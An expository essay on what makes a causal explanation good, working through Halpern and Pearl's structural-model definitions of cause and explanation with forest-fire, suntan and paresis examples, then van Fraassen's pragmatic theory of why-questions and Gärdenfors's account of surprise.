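# What Makes a Causal Explanation Good: Minimality, Novelty and the Listener

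## What is being asked for when someone asks why something happened?

A causal explanation answers the question "why did this happen?" by citing something that helped to bring the event about. Philosophers call the fact to be explained the explanandum, and whatever someone offers to explain it the explanans. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all study what makes one true causal explanation better than another. Two proposed requirements recur in their work. Minimality requires that the explanans contain nothing superfluous, and novelty requires that the person asking not already know it.

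Suppose a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought, and that it would not have caught fire with a slate roof, after a wet summer, or in air without oxygen. The thatch, the drought and the oxygen are then all causes of the fire. A neighbour who asks why the house burned will probably accept the thatch or the drought as an answer, but will take "because there was oxygen in the air" as a joke or an evasion. The selection problem is to say why people accept some of an event's true causes as explanations of it and reject others.

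The oxygen answer is odd but not false. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) discusses the philosopher David Lewis's remark that we sometimes single out one cause and call it "the" cause, "as if there were no others". In what the paper calls the egalitarian sense of "cause", a complete list of a forest fire's causes must include the oxygen and the dry wood as well as the lightning. Because mentioning the oxygen would be inappropriate, people may wrongly conclude that it was not a cause.

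Ignorance does not explain the preference either, because people rank causes even when they know that each one was necessary. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, report earlier findings that people name the match and not the oxygen as the cause of a fire, partly because oxygen is always present and lit matches are rare. In their own test, a casino player called Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar only if the left ball is green and the right one is blue. The 999 participants saw pictures showing how common each colour was in the boxes, learned that Joe had won, and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that drawing the green ball caused the win. They knew that Joe needed both draws to win, but they still tended to agree more when green balls were rarer. The result bears on explanation only indirectly,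 since participants rated a sentence about what caused the win and were not asked why Joe won.

Finding the causes and choosing among them are therefore separate tasks. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) also separates them, and adds a further process in which the listener evaluates the result. In *Plural Causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) argue from two experiments that people consider combinations of causes, such as "the dryness of the season and the strength of the wind", as candidates alongside single causes.

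Sometimes the wording of the question narrows the possible answers. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" asks why Adam rather than someone else ate it if the stress is on "Adam", and why he ate that rather than something else if the stress is on "apple". The neighbour's question has no such ambiguity, yet the thatch, the drought and the oxygen all remain possible answers. To say more about how they differ, we need a precise way to write down what depends on what.

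### Structural causal models

Older formal theories defined explanation in terms of logical deduction or statistical relevance, but neither captures the direction of explanation. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow but not vice versa, even though you can calculate either from the other. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) starts instead from structural causal models, whose notation includes the direction of causation.

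A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. The values of the exogenous variables come from outside the model. Each endogenous variable has an equation of its own, which gives its value once the values of the others are in place. Halpern and Pearl's standing example is a forest fire with two possible causes. Two arsonists each drop a lit match in a different part of a dry forest. Let A be 1 if the first arsonist drops his match and 0 if he does not, let B do the same for the second arsonist, and let F be 1 if the forest burns down. The arsonists' intentions, U₁ and U₂, are exogenous, so that

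A = U₁ and B = U₂.

The story has two versions, which differ only in the equation for F. If both matches are necessary to burn down the forest (the conjunctive version), then

F = min(A, B),

which is 1 only when A and B are both 1. If either match is enough (the disjunctive version), then

F = max(A, B),

which is 1 when at least one of them is.

A context is a setting of the exogenous variables. In models without feedback loops, the only kind at issue here, a context fixes the value of everything else, because one can solve the equations in order. The arsonists' intentions allow four contexts:

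| Context (U₁, U₂) | A | B | F if both are necessary | F if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the story as told, the context is (1, 1), and the forest burns in both versions.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, replacing that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaving the other equations unchanged. Suppose someone knocks the match out of the first arsonist's hand, so that A = 0 whatever he intends. In the conjunctive version, F is now 0 in every context. In the disjunctive version, the equation for F reduces to F = B, so the forest still burns because the second arsonist still drops his match. If a fire crew instead sets F to 0, A and B stay at 1, because neither of their equations contains F. This asymmetry is how the models represent the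 difference between the flagpole and its shadow.

Halpern and Pearl study causes with a model whose equations are already causal. This may look circular, but they reply that they are not trying to reduce causation to something else. The equations express general knowledge, for instance that dropped matches can start forest fires, and they use the model to answer questions about a particular fire.

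The choice of variables also partly determines what can be selected as a cause. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, only endogenous variables can be causes, so oxygen cannot be a cause in a model that treats it as exogenous or leaves it out. They suggest that an analyst of fires on Mount Everest might well include it. This seems right as a description of practice, but it hardly solves the selection problem, because it doesn't explain why oxygen belongs in the background at sea level. Halpern and Pearl accept that people will argue over which model is better, and think the choice of model is what they should be arguing about.

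### Actual causes and the but-for test

An actual cause is an event that in fact contributed to a particular outcome. The best-known way to identify one is the but-for test, which counts C as a cause of E if E would not have happened but for C. Applying the test in a structural model means intervening to remove C, keeping the context fixed, and checking whether E still happens. When both matches are necessary, the test gives the expected result. Setting A to 0 in the context (1, 1) makes F fall to 0, so the first match was a cause, and the same reasoning shows that the second was too.

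The but-for test fails when either match alone is enough to burn the forest. If A is 0, the forest still burns because of B, and if B is 0, it still burns because of A, so by this test neither match caused the fire. This is called overdetermination: more than one cause was present, and each would have sufficed alone. A similar problem arises in law when two fires advance on a house and the first burns it down, though the second would certainly have done so a little later. Juries regard the first fire as the actual cause, even though it fails the but-for test.

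Later definitions repair the test by holding some other variables fixed, if necessary at values they did not actually have. If B is fixed at 0, the forest burns if the first arsonist drops his match and doesn't burn otherwise, so his match now counts as a cause. Halpern and Pearl restrict what can be fixed. Among other things, they require that the outcome still occur under the altered settings when the candidate cause is left unchanged.

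The details of the definition of cause remain unsettled. Under the variant in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one, and Halpern doubts that anyone could prove a definition to be the right one. This may matter less for the theory of explanation than one would expect. Halpern and Pearl note that another definition of cause in the same framework could replace theirs in their definition of explanation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) presents a rival theory that also rests on actual causes, but it requires only a definition that counts both events as causes in cases of overdetermination.

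A repaired test of this kind treats all causes equally. Each match is an actual cause in both versions of the forest fire, and in a model of the house fire with a variable for oxygen, the oxygen would be a cause along with the thatch. The test therefore identifies the causes an explanation has to draw on but does not choose among them. The two versions of the forest fire show that a cause may not be an adequate explanation by itself. Where either match was enough, "the first arsonist did it" can be a complete answer. Where both were necessary, the first arsonist is just as much a cause, but Halpern and Pearl observe that naming him alone to someone who did not know there were two arsonists would only start a search for his accomplice.

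### What the asker already knows

That last difference depends on what the person asking had already worked out. Halpern and Pearl represent this as an epistemic state, K, which is the set of situations that the asker still considers possible. A situation is a causal model together with a context. Someone who asks why the forest burned knows that it burned, so K contains only situations in which it did.

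Suppose first that the asker knows the equations and knows that only arson could have started the fire. If either match was enough, three of the four contexts in the table are compatible with the fire, namely (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The asker does not know who did it, so an answer can tell him. If both matches were necessary, only (1, 1) is compatible with the fire, so he can work out for himself that both arsonists dropped their matches, and there is nothing left to explain to him. If lightning and unattended campfires are also possible, K grows, and he has something to ask about again.

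An asker may instead know all the particular facts and lack the equations. Harding and colleagues adapt the burning house from the philosopher Jan Faye to make a case of this sort. Bob knows that the house had a thatched roof and that there had been a drought. What he does not know is how fires start. Let R stand for the thatched roof, D for the drought and F for the fire, all of which have the value 1. Bob considers four equations possible:

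- F = R: only the roof matters.
- F = D: only the drought matters.
- F = min(R, D): both are necessary.
- F = max(R, D): either is enough.

The four members of his epistemic state contain the same facts about the house but differ in what would have happened had those facts been different. If Alice, who knows the truth, tells him that the house burned because its roof was thatched, he can rule out F = D, since under that equation the roof was not a cause. He has learned something about what the burning depended on, but no new fact about the house. Someone who asks "Why did this happen?" can therefore be asking for a missing fact or for what the event depended on, and the wording of the question does not show which.

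If Bob already takes it for granted that there was air around the house and that fires need it, telling him about the oxygen rules out none of the four possibilities. Halpern and Pearl hold that when oxygen is present in every situation the asker considers possible, its presence cannot be part of an explanation for him.

### Where the accounts divide

Theories of explanation differ on where minimality and novelty come from. Halpern and Pearl include both in the definition, so a candidate that lacks either is not an explanation. Harding and colleagues include neither. They hold that an answer to a why-question must cite a cause, and that it is good to the extent that it helps the listener with what he is trying to do. Short answers and new information usually help, but when they don't, a good explanation may be longer than it could have been or repeat something the listener already knew. The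 philosopher Michael Strevens holds that the audience matters only to how scientists present their explanations. He compares studying communicative conventions to an astronomer's studying atmospheric distortion to get a clearer view of the stars. Faye (2019), in *The Pragmatic-Rhetorical Theory of Explanation*, divides the field into formal-logical, ontological and pragmatic views, and sees little prospect of agreement among them.

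Halpern and Pearl also take the listener into account. Their definition makes an explanation relative to K, and they need K to state the novelty requirement. In one of their examples, taken from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. For someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer, his job is the explanation. For someone who knows about his job but not about asbestos, the explanation may instead describe the connection between asbestos and cancer. Both formal theories therefore include the listener's knowledge, but they differ in how they include it and in whether they include the listener's aims as well.

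Bob's case shows why aims might matter. "Because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" each eliminate one of his four possibilities. If he thinks all four equally likely, the two answers are equally informative about which equation is true, and nothing in K favours either. But Harding and colleagues add that Bob lives nearby in his own thatched house and is wondering whether to replace the roof.

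## What do Halpern and Pearl require of an explanation?

In a 2005 journal article, Halpern and Pearl define an explanation, roughly, as a fact that the asker is not sure of but that, if true, would be a cause of the explanandum, whichever of the possibilities he has in mind is the real one. Bob's plans for his own roof are irrelevant under this definition because it depends on what he knows, not on why he wants the answer.

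They first state the definition for an asker who knows the causal model M and is unsure only about the context, so that K is simply a set of contexts. Let φ be the explanandum. The explanans consists of one or more facts about endogenous variables, such as "A = 1 and B = 1", which they abbreviate to X = x. The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in M when the context is u, and ¬ means "not". X = x is then an explanation of φ relative to K if it meets four conditions:

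- EX1: (M, u) ⊨ φ for every u in K. The asker takes it as established that φ happened.
- EX2: X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in (M, u) for every u in K such that (M, u) ⊨ X = x. Wherever the explanans is true, it is also a cause, in a sense that needs some explaining.
- EX3: no proper part of X = x satisfies EX2.
- EX4: (M, u) ⊨ ¬(X = x) for some u in K, and (M, u′) ⊨ X = x for some u′ in K. The asker neither knows the explanans to be true nor has ruled it out.

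EX3 is the minimality requirement, and the half of EX4 about ¬(X = x) is the novelty requirement. None of the four conditions requires the explanans to be true. Halpern and Pearl remark that one could easily add this requirement without making a significant difference to their discussion.

### Sufficient causes

In the 2005 paper, a "sufficient cause" is an actual cause, possibly with irrelevant facts added. If "the first arsonist dropped a lit match" is an actual cause of the forest fire, then "the first arsonist dropped a lit match and sneezed" is a sufficient cause of it. The term is misleading because it does not mean a cause that guarantees its effect. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2002) use a better name, "weak cause", in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*.

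For X = x to be a sufficient cause of φ in a context, both must be true there. It must also be possible to divide the endogenous variables into a group Z, which includes X, and a group W, and to find other values x′ for X and some values w′ for W, such that:

- (a) setting X to x′ and W to w′ makes φ false;
- (b) φ stays true as long as X keeps the value x, even if one sets any of the variables in W to w′ and returns any of those in Z to their original values.

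Part (a) is the but-for test, except that it allows other things to be changed at the same time. Part (b) limits those changes, because changing enough other things could make an irrelevant event look like a cause. Halpern and Pearl say the aim is to allow only changes that leave active causal processes alone. An actual cause is a sufficient cause with no part that is itself a sufficient cause.

Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved that, on this definition, an actual cause is always a single fact. But an explanation can contain several, because EX2 applies to every context in K where the explanans is true, and a fact that is a cause in some of those contexts may be irrelevant in others. Adding a second fact reduces the number of contexts in which the explanans is true, and so can exclude those where the first fact is irrelevant.

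### The forest fire under the four conditions

Suppose either match is enough and only the two arsonists could have started the fire. K then contains the contexts (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). One candidate explanation is "the first arsonist did it", or A = 1.

EX1 holds because the forest burns in all three contexts. EX2 holds because A = 1 is a cause of the fire in both contexts where it is true, (1, 0) and (1, 1). In (1, 0), the forest would not have burned without his match. In (1, 1), his match also counts as a cause because the forest would not have burned without it if B were set to 0. EX3 holds because A = 1 is a single fact, with no smaller part that could satisfy EX2. EX4 holds because A is 0 in (0, 1) and 1 in the other two contexts.

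So for this asker, "the first arsonist did it" is an explanation and, by the same reasoning, "the second arsonist did it" is too. Eiter and Lukasiewicz note that "both did it" is not an explanation, because A = 1 satisfies EX2 without B = 1. This holds even if both arsonists did drop their matches.

When both matches are necessary and nothing else could have started the fire, K contains only (1, 1). A = 1 still satisfies the first three conditions, but it fails EX4 because it is true throughout K. Every other true statement about the fire fails EX4 for the same reason, so the fire has no explanation for someone in this position. Halpern and Pearl accept this result because that person already knows why the forest burned.

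Other possible causes change this. Let L be 1 if lightning struck, and suppose lightning alone is enough but the matches work only together, so that

F = max(L, min(A, B)).

The asker considers three situations possible:

- only the first arsonist dropped a match, and lightning struck;
- only the second arsonist dropped a match, and lightning struck;
- both dropped matches, and there was no lightning.

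"The first arsonist did it" now fails EX2, because his match was not a cause in the case where he acted alone and lightning struck. Removing the lightning and adding a second match would make the fire depend on his match, but part (b) of the test forbids this, because if only the lightning were removed, the forest would not burn even though he had dropped his match. "Both did it" passes EX2, because it is true only where there was no lightning, and there each match was necessary. The pair is minimal because neither half would pass EX2 alone. It is also neither known nor ruled out, so it is an explanation.

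"Lightning struck" is an explanation for the same asker even if none did. If he learns in advance that the first arsonist dropped a match, K no longer includes the situation where only the second did. "The second arsonist did it" then becomes an explanation by itself, and "both did it" stops being one because the first arsonist's part is now superfluous.

If either match is enough and lightning is also possible, each arsonist's match is a cause wherever he dropped one, and each is an explanation alone. The results for the two answers are as follows:

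| Matches | Other causes possible? | "The first arsonist did it" | "Both did it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No | Explanation | Fails EX3 |
| Either is enough | Yes | Explanation | Fails EX3 |
| Both are necessary | No | Fails EX4 | Fails EX3 and EX4 |
| Both are necessary | Yes | Fails EX2 | Explanation |

The exact wording of the explanandum also matters. In an example that Halpern and Pearl take from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain falls in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and the forest burns in June. Without the rain, it would have burned in May. On their account, the April rain can explain why there was a fire in June, but not why there was a fire at all, since the storms would have started one either way.

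Halpern and Pearl count the rain as a cause of the June fire even in a context where the only storm was in June. They get this result by considering what would have happened if there had also been a storm in May. It seems strange to credit the rain with preventing a May fire when there was no May storm to start one.

### Answers of the form "either this or that"

The explanans can join facts with "and" but not with "or". Halpern and Pearl admit that it makes perfect sense to say that something happened because of one thing or another, without knowing which. They exclude such answers because EX4 works badly for them. Suppose the only possible causes of the fire are two arsonists working together, lightning, and an unattended campfire. "It was the arsonists, lightning or a campfire" is true throughout K and so fails EX4, but "it was the arsonists or lightning" passes. If we add explosions and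 spontaneous combustion to the list, an answer that names every possible cause except one still passes. Halpern and Pearl call the distinction between naming all the causes and naming all but one artificial. They also found no reasonable way to state minimality for disjunctions.

Halpern and Pearl advise putting the disjunction into the model. Replacing A and B with a single variable that is 1 when at least one arsonist drops a match makes "there was an arsonist" a possible explanation. But the modeller has to anticipate which vague answers people might want to give.

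### When the asker does not know the causal model

If the asker is also unsure how things work, K contains situations with different models, and an explanation becomes a pair (ψ, X = x). ψ is a statement about causal relations, such as "prayers do not cause fires", and X = x is a fact or set of facts, as before. ψ restricts the models under consideration to those in which it is true in every context.

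Halpern and Pearl adjust EX2 and EX3 to match and leave EX1 and EX4 unchanged. EX2 now requires X = x to be a sufficient cause of φ in each situation in K where X = x is true and the model satisfies ψ. EX3 now requires that shortening X = x, or replacing ψ with a less restrictive statement, would violate EX2. EX4 still applies to X = x and not to ψ.

They illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Michael Scriven. Paresis, a disease of the nervous system, develops only in people who have had syphilis for a long time, and only in a few of them. Someone who knows this, and knows that a patient has paresis, can infer the syphilis and needs no explanation. Someone who doesn't know how the two diseases are related can be given an explanation that pairs a description of the causal model with the fact that the patient had syphilis.

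The general definition works less well for an asker who knows the facts but not the model. Mr Johansson's acquaintance knows that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos but not that asbestos causes cancer. The natural explanation would pair the causal link with the job, but this pair fails EX4 because the acquaintance already knows about the job. The same problem arises for Bob, who knows about both the thatch and the drought. Read literally, the definition gives Bob no explanation, although telling him how the fire depended on the roof would answer his question. The definition could easily be repaired by requiring only that the asker not already know the pair as a whole.

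### Partial explanations and explanatory power

EX2 allows no exceptions, so a single context can disqualify an otherwise good explanation. In Halpern and Pearl's example, again from Gärdenfors, Victoria has a suntan. She may have been on holiday in the Canary Islands, it may have been sunny there, and she may have visited a tanning salon. The explanation "she went to the Canary Islands" fails EX2, although most people would accept it, because K includes a context in which she went, it was cloudy, and she got her tan at the salon. In that context, the holiday is not a cause of the tan. The complete explanation is "she went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny".

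To deal with such cases, they suppose that the asker assigns probabilities, written Pr, to the contexts in K. They remove from K the contexts in which X = x is true but is not a sufficient cause of φ, and write K* for what is left (their own symbol is longer). If X = x is an explanation relative to K*, it is a partial explanation relative to K, and its goodness is

Pr(K* | X = x).

The goodness of a partial explanation is the probability that the explanans is a cause of φ, given that the explanans is true. If the asker thinks it 90% likely that the islands were sunny, given that Victoria went there and came back tanned, then her holiday is a partial explanation with goodness 0.9. This figure takes the tan into account. Someone who thought sun was 90% likely before seeing her should now think it more likely, because a tan is some evidence of sun.

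Some partial explanations cannot be completed. Suppose a television has sound but no picture. Its owner knows that a faulty picture tube can cause this, but also that the picture sometimes disappears for reasons he cannot identify, which the model represents by an exogenous variable. If the tube is faulty and the unknown factor is also at work, the screen would have been blank even with a working tube. The test for causes allows no changes to exogenous variables, so the faulty tube is not a cause in that context. If the owner thinks that a faulty tube comes with the unknown factor 10% of the time, the faulty tube is a partial explanation with goodness 0.9. He cannot raise this to 1 by adding another fact, because only endogenous variables can appear in an explanation.

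Simply naming the unknown factor changes the result. If the modeller adds an endogenous variable that copies it, the factor becomes an explanation of the missing picture. The tube also becomes a complete explanation, because the factor can now be switched off in the test, and the picture then depends on the tube. Halpern and Pearl compare this to introducing gods to explain the otherwise inexplicable, and to naming a cluster of symptoms in medicine and then citing the name as an explanation. They are right that people do this, but the owner has learned nothing about his television, and it is hard to see why a new label should improve his explanation of the blank screen.

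High goodness does not make an explanation interesting, as the oxygen in the forest shows. EX4 excludes oxygen if the asker is certain that it was present. But suppose he thinks it barely possible that some other gas supported the fire. EX4 is then satisfied, and the oxygen becomes a very good partial explanation. To capture what is wrong with it, Halpern and Pearl define explanatory power as

Pr⁻(K* | X = x),

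where Pr⁻ gives the asker's probabilities before he learned that φ had happened. Goodness takes the fire for granted and explanatory power does not. Oxygen has very little explanatory power, since forests surrounded by oxygen seldom burn, while a dropped match has a lot.

Gärdenfors had measured explanatory power by Pr⁻(φ | X = x), the probability of the explanandum given the explanans. A falling barometer has high power to explain rain by that measure but none by Halpern and Pearl's, because the barometer is not a cause of the rain in any context.

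An explanation can now be judged by its probability, its goodness and its explanatory power, but improving one can lower another. Adding "and it was sunny" to the explanation that Victoria went on holiday raises its goodness from 0.9 to 1 but lowers its probability by one tenth. More powerful explanations also tend to be more detailed and therefore less likely to be true. Halpern and Pearl say that their definition does not resolve this tension. It lets us score two partial explanations on each measure, but not rank them when the scores disagree.

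### The 2016 revision

Halpern revised the definition of explanation in his 2016 book *Actual Causality*. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) restates the new version, and *Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024) repeats it from the book almost word for word.

The revision uses a different definition of cause, from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, which allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. This resolves the April rain example, because one can no longer appeal to a storm in May that never happened. But it creates a new difficulty when either match is enough to start the fire and both arsonists dropped one. With B held at its actual value of 1, removing the first match changes nothing. Only removing both matches prevents the fire, so the actual cause is the pair, and each match is merely part of it. If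 Halpern had kept the old EX2, "the first arsonist did it" would no longer have been an explanation.

The revised definition therefore has these conditions:

- EX1(a): in every context in K where X = x and φ are both true, at least one of the facts in X = x is an actual cause of φ or part of one.
- EX1(b): in every context in K, intervening to set X to x results in φ.
- EX2: no proper part of X = x satisfies both halves of EX1.
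- EX3: X = x and φ are both true in at least one context in K.

EX1(b) requires sufficiency in something like the ordinary sense. Chockler and Halpern point out that the 2005 definition had no corresponding condition, and that what the older paper called sufficiency was closer to necessity. The new definition also no longer requires the asker to know that φ happened, so K can include contexts in which φ didn't happen.

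The same label now refers to different things in different papers:

| Requirement | 2005 | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| The asker knows the explanandum | EX1 | None |
| The explanans has a causal role wherever it is true | EX2 | EX1(a) |
| The explanans is enough in every context in K | None | EX1(b) |
| Minimality | EX3 | EX2 |
| The asker considers the explanans possible | EX4, in part | EX3 |
| The asker does not already know the explanans | EX4, in part | EX4, optional |

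The last row matters most for novelty. Chockler and Halpern leave the requirement out. Halpern keeps it as EX4, but only as a test of whether an explanation is "nontrivial", which requires a context in K where φ is true and the explanans is false. Halpern and Pass do the same in *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025). The requirement that the explanans be unknown, which once applied to every explanation, is now optional.

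Halpern's forest fire example shows the effect. He replaces one of the two matches with lightning and lets K include all four combinations of lightning and match, even those without a fire. If either is enough to start the fire, each is an explanation. If both are necessary, only the two together are an explanation, because a match would not burn the forest in a context without lightning.

Now suppose that a fire requires both lightning and a match, and that the asker knows lightning struck. K contains two contexts, one with a match and one without. Dropping a match results in a fire in both, so "someone dropped a match" is an explanation. It is trivial because anyone who sees the fire can work out that there was a match. Under the 2005 definition, the asker's knowledge of the fire would have left only one context in K, so there would have been no explanation.

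A nontrivial explanation can include something the asker already knows if the causal condition, EX1(a), requires it. Halpern and Pass describe an asker who knows that Suzy threw a rock at a bottle and that the bottle shattered, but not whether Billy also threw one. He considers three possibilities: Suzy threw alone, both threw and her rock arrived first, or both threw and Billy's arrived first. "Suzy threw" fails EX1(a) where Billy's rock arrived first, and "Billy threw" fails it where Suzy's did. "Suzy and Billy both threw" passes, because wherever it is true, one of the two throws was a cause. So the explanation has to mention Suzy's throw, even though the asker knew about it and either throw was enough to break the bottle.

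In *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, McAreavey and Liu (2023) compare the old and new conditions and conclude that the new ones work better. Their examples support this less strongly than McAreavey and Liu suggest. In one example, either lightning or a match is enough to cause a fire, and K contains every context. The old definition yields no explanation, but only because K includes a context without a fire, which EX1 forbids. If that context is removed, as Halpern and Pearl intended, the lightning and the match are each explanations under the old definition too.

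In another example, either lightning or a match together with spilled benzine is enough to start a fire. The asker knows that lightning struck, and that if anyone dropped a match, there was benzine as well. McAreavey and Liu find that the old conditions produce four awkward explanations, including "lightning struck and nobody dropped a match", while the new ones produce a single nontrivial explanation, the match. But McAreavey and Liu combine the old conditions, from 2005, with the later definition of cause. With the definition Halpern and Pearl used in 2005, the match is the only explanation under the old conditions too.

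McAreavey and Liu also report Borner's objection that the answer should mention the benzine. The definition leaves it out because the asker could deduce it from the match, but Borner doubts that real people draw every such inference.

The new sufficiency condition matters more in cases like paresis. If K includes contexts in which a patient with syphilis would not have developed paresis, then syphilis fails EX1(b) and is at best a partial explanation. Chockler and Halpern therefore give partial explanations two scores, α and β. The explanans must satisfy EX1(a) with probability at least α, given that it and φ are both true, and setting X to x must result in φ with probability at least β.

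For Victoria's holiday, α can still be as high as 0.9. If K includes contexts in which she has no tan, β depends on how likely a trip to the islands was to give her one, from the sun or a salon. β partly captures what explanatory power measures. Like explanatory power, it is low for the barometer as an explanation of rain, because pushing the needle down does not cause rain.

"Goodness" therefore means a single number in 2005 and a pair of numbers in 2024. Eiter and Lukasiewicz also call the 2005 goodness "explanatory power", although Halpern and Pearl had introduced explanatory power as a separate measure to supplement it.

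## Why do some philosophers judge explanations by their audience?

Halpern and Pearl's definition depends on what the asker knows but not on what interests him. Several philosophers think interests matter just as much. Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson in which four people state the cause of a road death. A physician cites multiple haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defect in the brakes, and a town planner the tall shrubbery at the bend. All four can be right and can agree on every fact about the accident.

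Van Fraassen remarks that philosophers who looked for an objective rule to pick out "the" cause proposed conflicting rules. Lewis White Beck said the cause is the factor we control most, while Ernest Nagel argued that it is often one we do not control. Braithwaite chose the unknown factors, and David Bohm chose the most variable ones. Van Fraassen thinks they disagree because what stands out as the cause depends on a person's interests and point of view.

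He also holds that, in a sense, the four answers cannot be combined. The planner treats the car and its brakes as fixed and says the accident need not have happened if the view had been clear. The carriage-builder treats the shrubbery as fixed and says the same about better brakes. Each varies what the other keeps fixed, and van Fraassen says nobody can vary something and keep it fixed at the same time.

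A structural causal model casts doubt on this last claim. Let S, B and N be 1 if there was shrubbery at the bend, a defect in the brakes and a negligent driver, and suppose that the crash (C) required all three:

C = min(S, B, N).

The death depends on the haemorrhage, which depends on the crash. Setting S to 0 prevents the death, and so does setting B to 0. Both results hold in the same causal model, so the planner and the carriage-builder do not contradict each other. On this reading, the causes of the death are the same for everyone, and each person picks a different part of the model.

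Van Fraassen would reply that the truth of a counterfactual varies with context. Suppose a fuse leads into a barrel of gunpowder. One person says that if Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion. Another, who knows how cautious Tom is, says there wouldn't be one, because Tom would disconnect the fuse first. Van Fraassen thinks that they are keeping different things fixed and that neither is objectively wrong. But an intervention removes the ambiguity, since it lights the fuse and leaves it connected to the barrel. The second speaker is reasoning about what Tom would have done beforehand. Context may determine which claim a speaker is making, but the truth of either claim depends on facts about Tom and the fuse.

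The single-model reading works less well when the person asking does not want a cause. In van Fraassen's example, one can answer that blood circulates because the heart pumps it, or that it circulates to bring oxygen to the tissues. The second answer gives a function, and a model of how the heart moves the blood has no variable for that function. Here the kind of relevance does seem to change with the question.

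### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, a reprinted part of the same book, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He identifies the question with three things:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩.

P is the topic, the fact the asker wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P, such as Adam's eating the apple and his eating a pear. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason counts as an answer.

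The contrast class accounts for the puzzle about paresis. If a mother asks why her eldest son has the disease and her other sons do not, "he had untreated syphilis" is a good answer. If the conversation has established that every member of his country club had untreated syphilis, and someone asks why he has paresis rather than another member, there is no answer. Halpern and Pearl make the explanation depend on what the asker knows about syphilis, while van Fraassen makes it depend on whom the asker is comparing the patient with.

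A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true if P and A are true and the other members of X are false, but it counts as an answer only if A bears the relation R to P and X. The word "because" signals only that A is relevant. Suppose someone asks van Fraassen why he got up at seven. If the person wants to know what led up to it, he can say "because the milkman's clatter woke me". If the person wants a motive, he would still mention the clatter but would not say "because", since he had no particular reason to get up.

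Van Fraassen also uses R to account for the direction of explanation, which seemed fixed in the case of the flagpole and its shadow. In his story, a nobleman builds a tower where he killed a maid he had loved. He makes it so high that at every sunset its shadow covers the terrace where he first declared his love. Here the shadow seems to explain the height. But we can also describe the case with a causal model in which the nobleman's wish for a long shadow caused him to build high, and the height then caused the shadow. The wish and the shadow are different variables, so the direction of causation doesn't reverse.

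To evaluate "because A", van Fraassen proposes three tests:

- How probable is A, given what the people in the conversation accept?
- How far does A favour P over the other members of X?
- How does A compare with other possible answers? Another answer may be more probable, favour P more, or make A irrelevant.

An answer can favour P even while making it less probable. In van Fraassen's numerical example, ten possibilities start with a probability of 0.099 each. The answer lowers one of them to 0.090 and the other nine to about 0.00001, which makes that one stand out.

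An answer can become irrelevant when we learn more. Suppose a university admits a smaller proportion of women than of men, and it rejects Janet. "Janet is a woman" seems to help explain why. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women tend to apply to departments that admit fewer people. Once we know that Janet applied in history, her sex makes no further difference to her chances, so "she applied in history" is the better answer.

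The second test has to leave out the fact that P happened, or P would have a probability of 1 and nothing could favour it. Halpern and Pearl's measure of explanatory power leaves out the explanandum for a similar reason. Van Fraassen admits that he cannot say much about which other facts to leave out, and he gives no formula for combining the tests. None of the tests requires novelty, and an answer that everyone in the conversation already accepts as certain gets the highest possible mark on the first test.

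### Can anything explain anything?

The best-known objection to this theory is that it places no formal restriction on the relevance relation R. In *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, first published in 1987, Salmon and Kitcher (1997) argue that almost anything could then count as an answer to almost any question. If R relates the colour of a neighbour's cat to the burning of a house, for example, "Because the cat is grey" is a relevant answer to "Why did the house burn?"

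This answer would score low on the tests, because the cat's colour does not make a fire any more likely than no fire. The tests help less with a falling barometer, which does favour a storm over fine weather. The third test may rank the falling barometer below a fall in air pressure, but the barometer still counts as an answer unless R excludes it. Van Fraassen says the tests are not meant to solve problems of this kind, so R has to solve them.

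Van Fraassen holds that the further merits of a good explanation are pragmatic and give no extra reason to believe the theory that supplies it. Salmon and Kitcher present him with a dilemma about R, the relevance relation between an explanation and what it explains. If he leaves R unrestricted, anything can count as an explanation. If he restricts it, he must accept an objective explanatory virtue, which he wants to avoid.

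Van Fraassen's defenders reply that people cannot choose R at will. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context, and *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993) also defends van Fraassen. Van Fraassen himself had written that a factor is explanatorily relevant only if it is scientifically relevant, and that context then determines which of the scientifically relevant factors are explanatorily relevant. This excludes the cat, but it is a remark about science and not part of the formal definition. Elsewhere he allows even witches' spells to count as relevant before the evaluation begins. The objection therefore succeeds against the formal theory. The simplest repair is to require that A be something P causally depended on, at least when the asker wants a cause. Context then determines which of the causes is relevant, as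 in the single-model reading of Hanson's example.

### Explanation and surprise

In *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations* (1980), Peter Gärdenfors holds that an explanation must raise the "belief value" of the fact it explains, which is the fact's probability relative to what the person asking knows. On his account, an explanation is information that would have made the fact less surprising to that person if they had known it before learning the fact.

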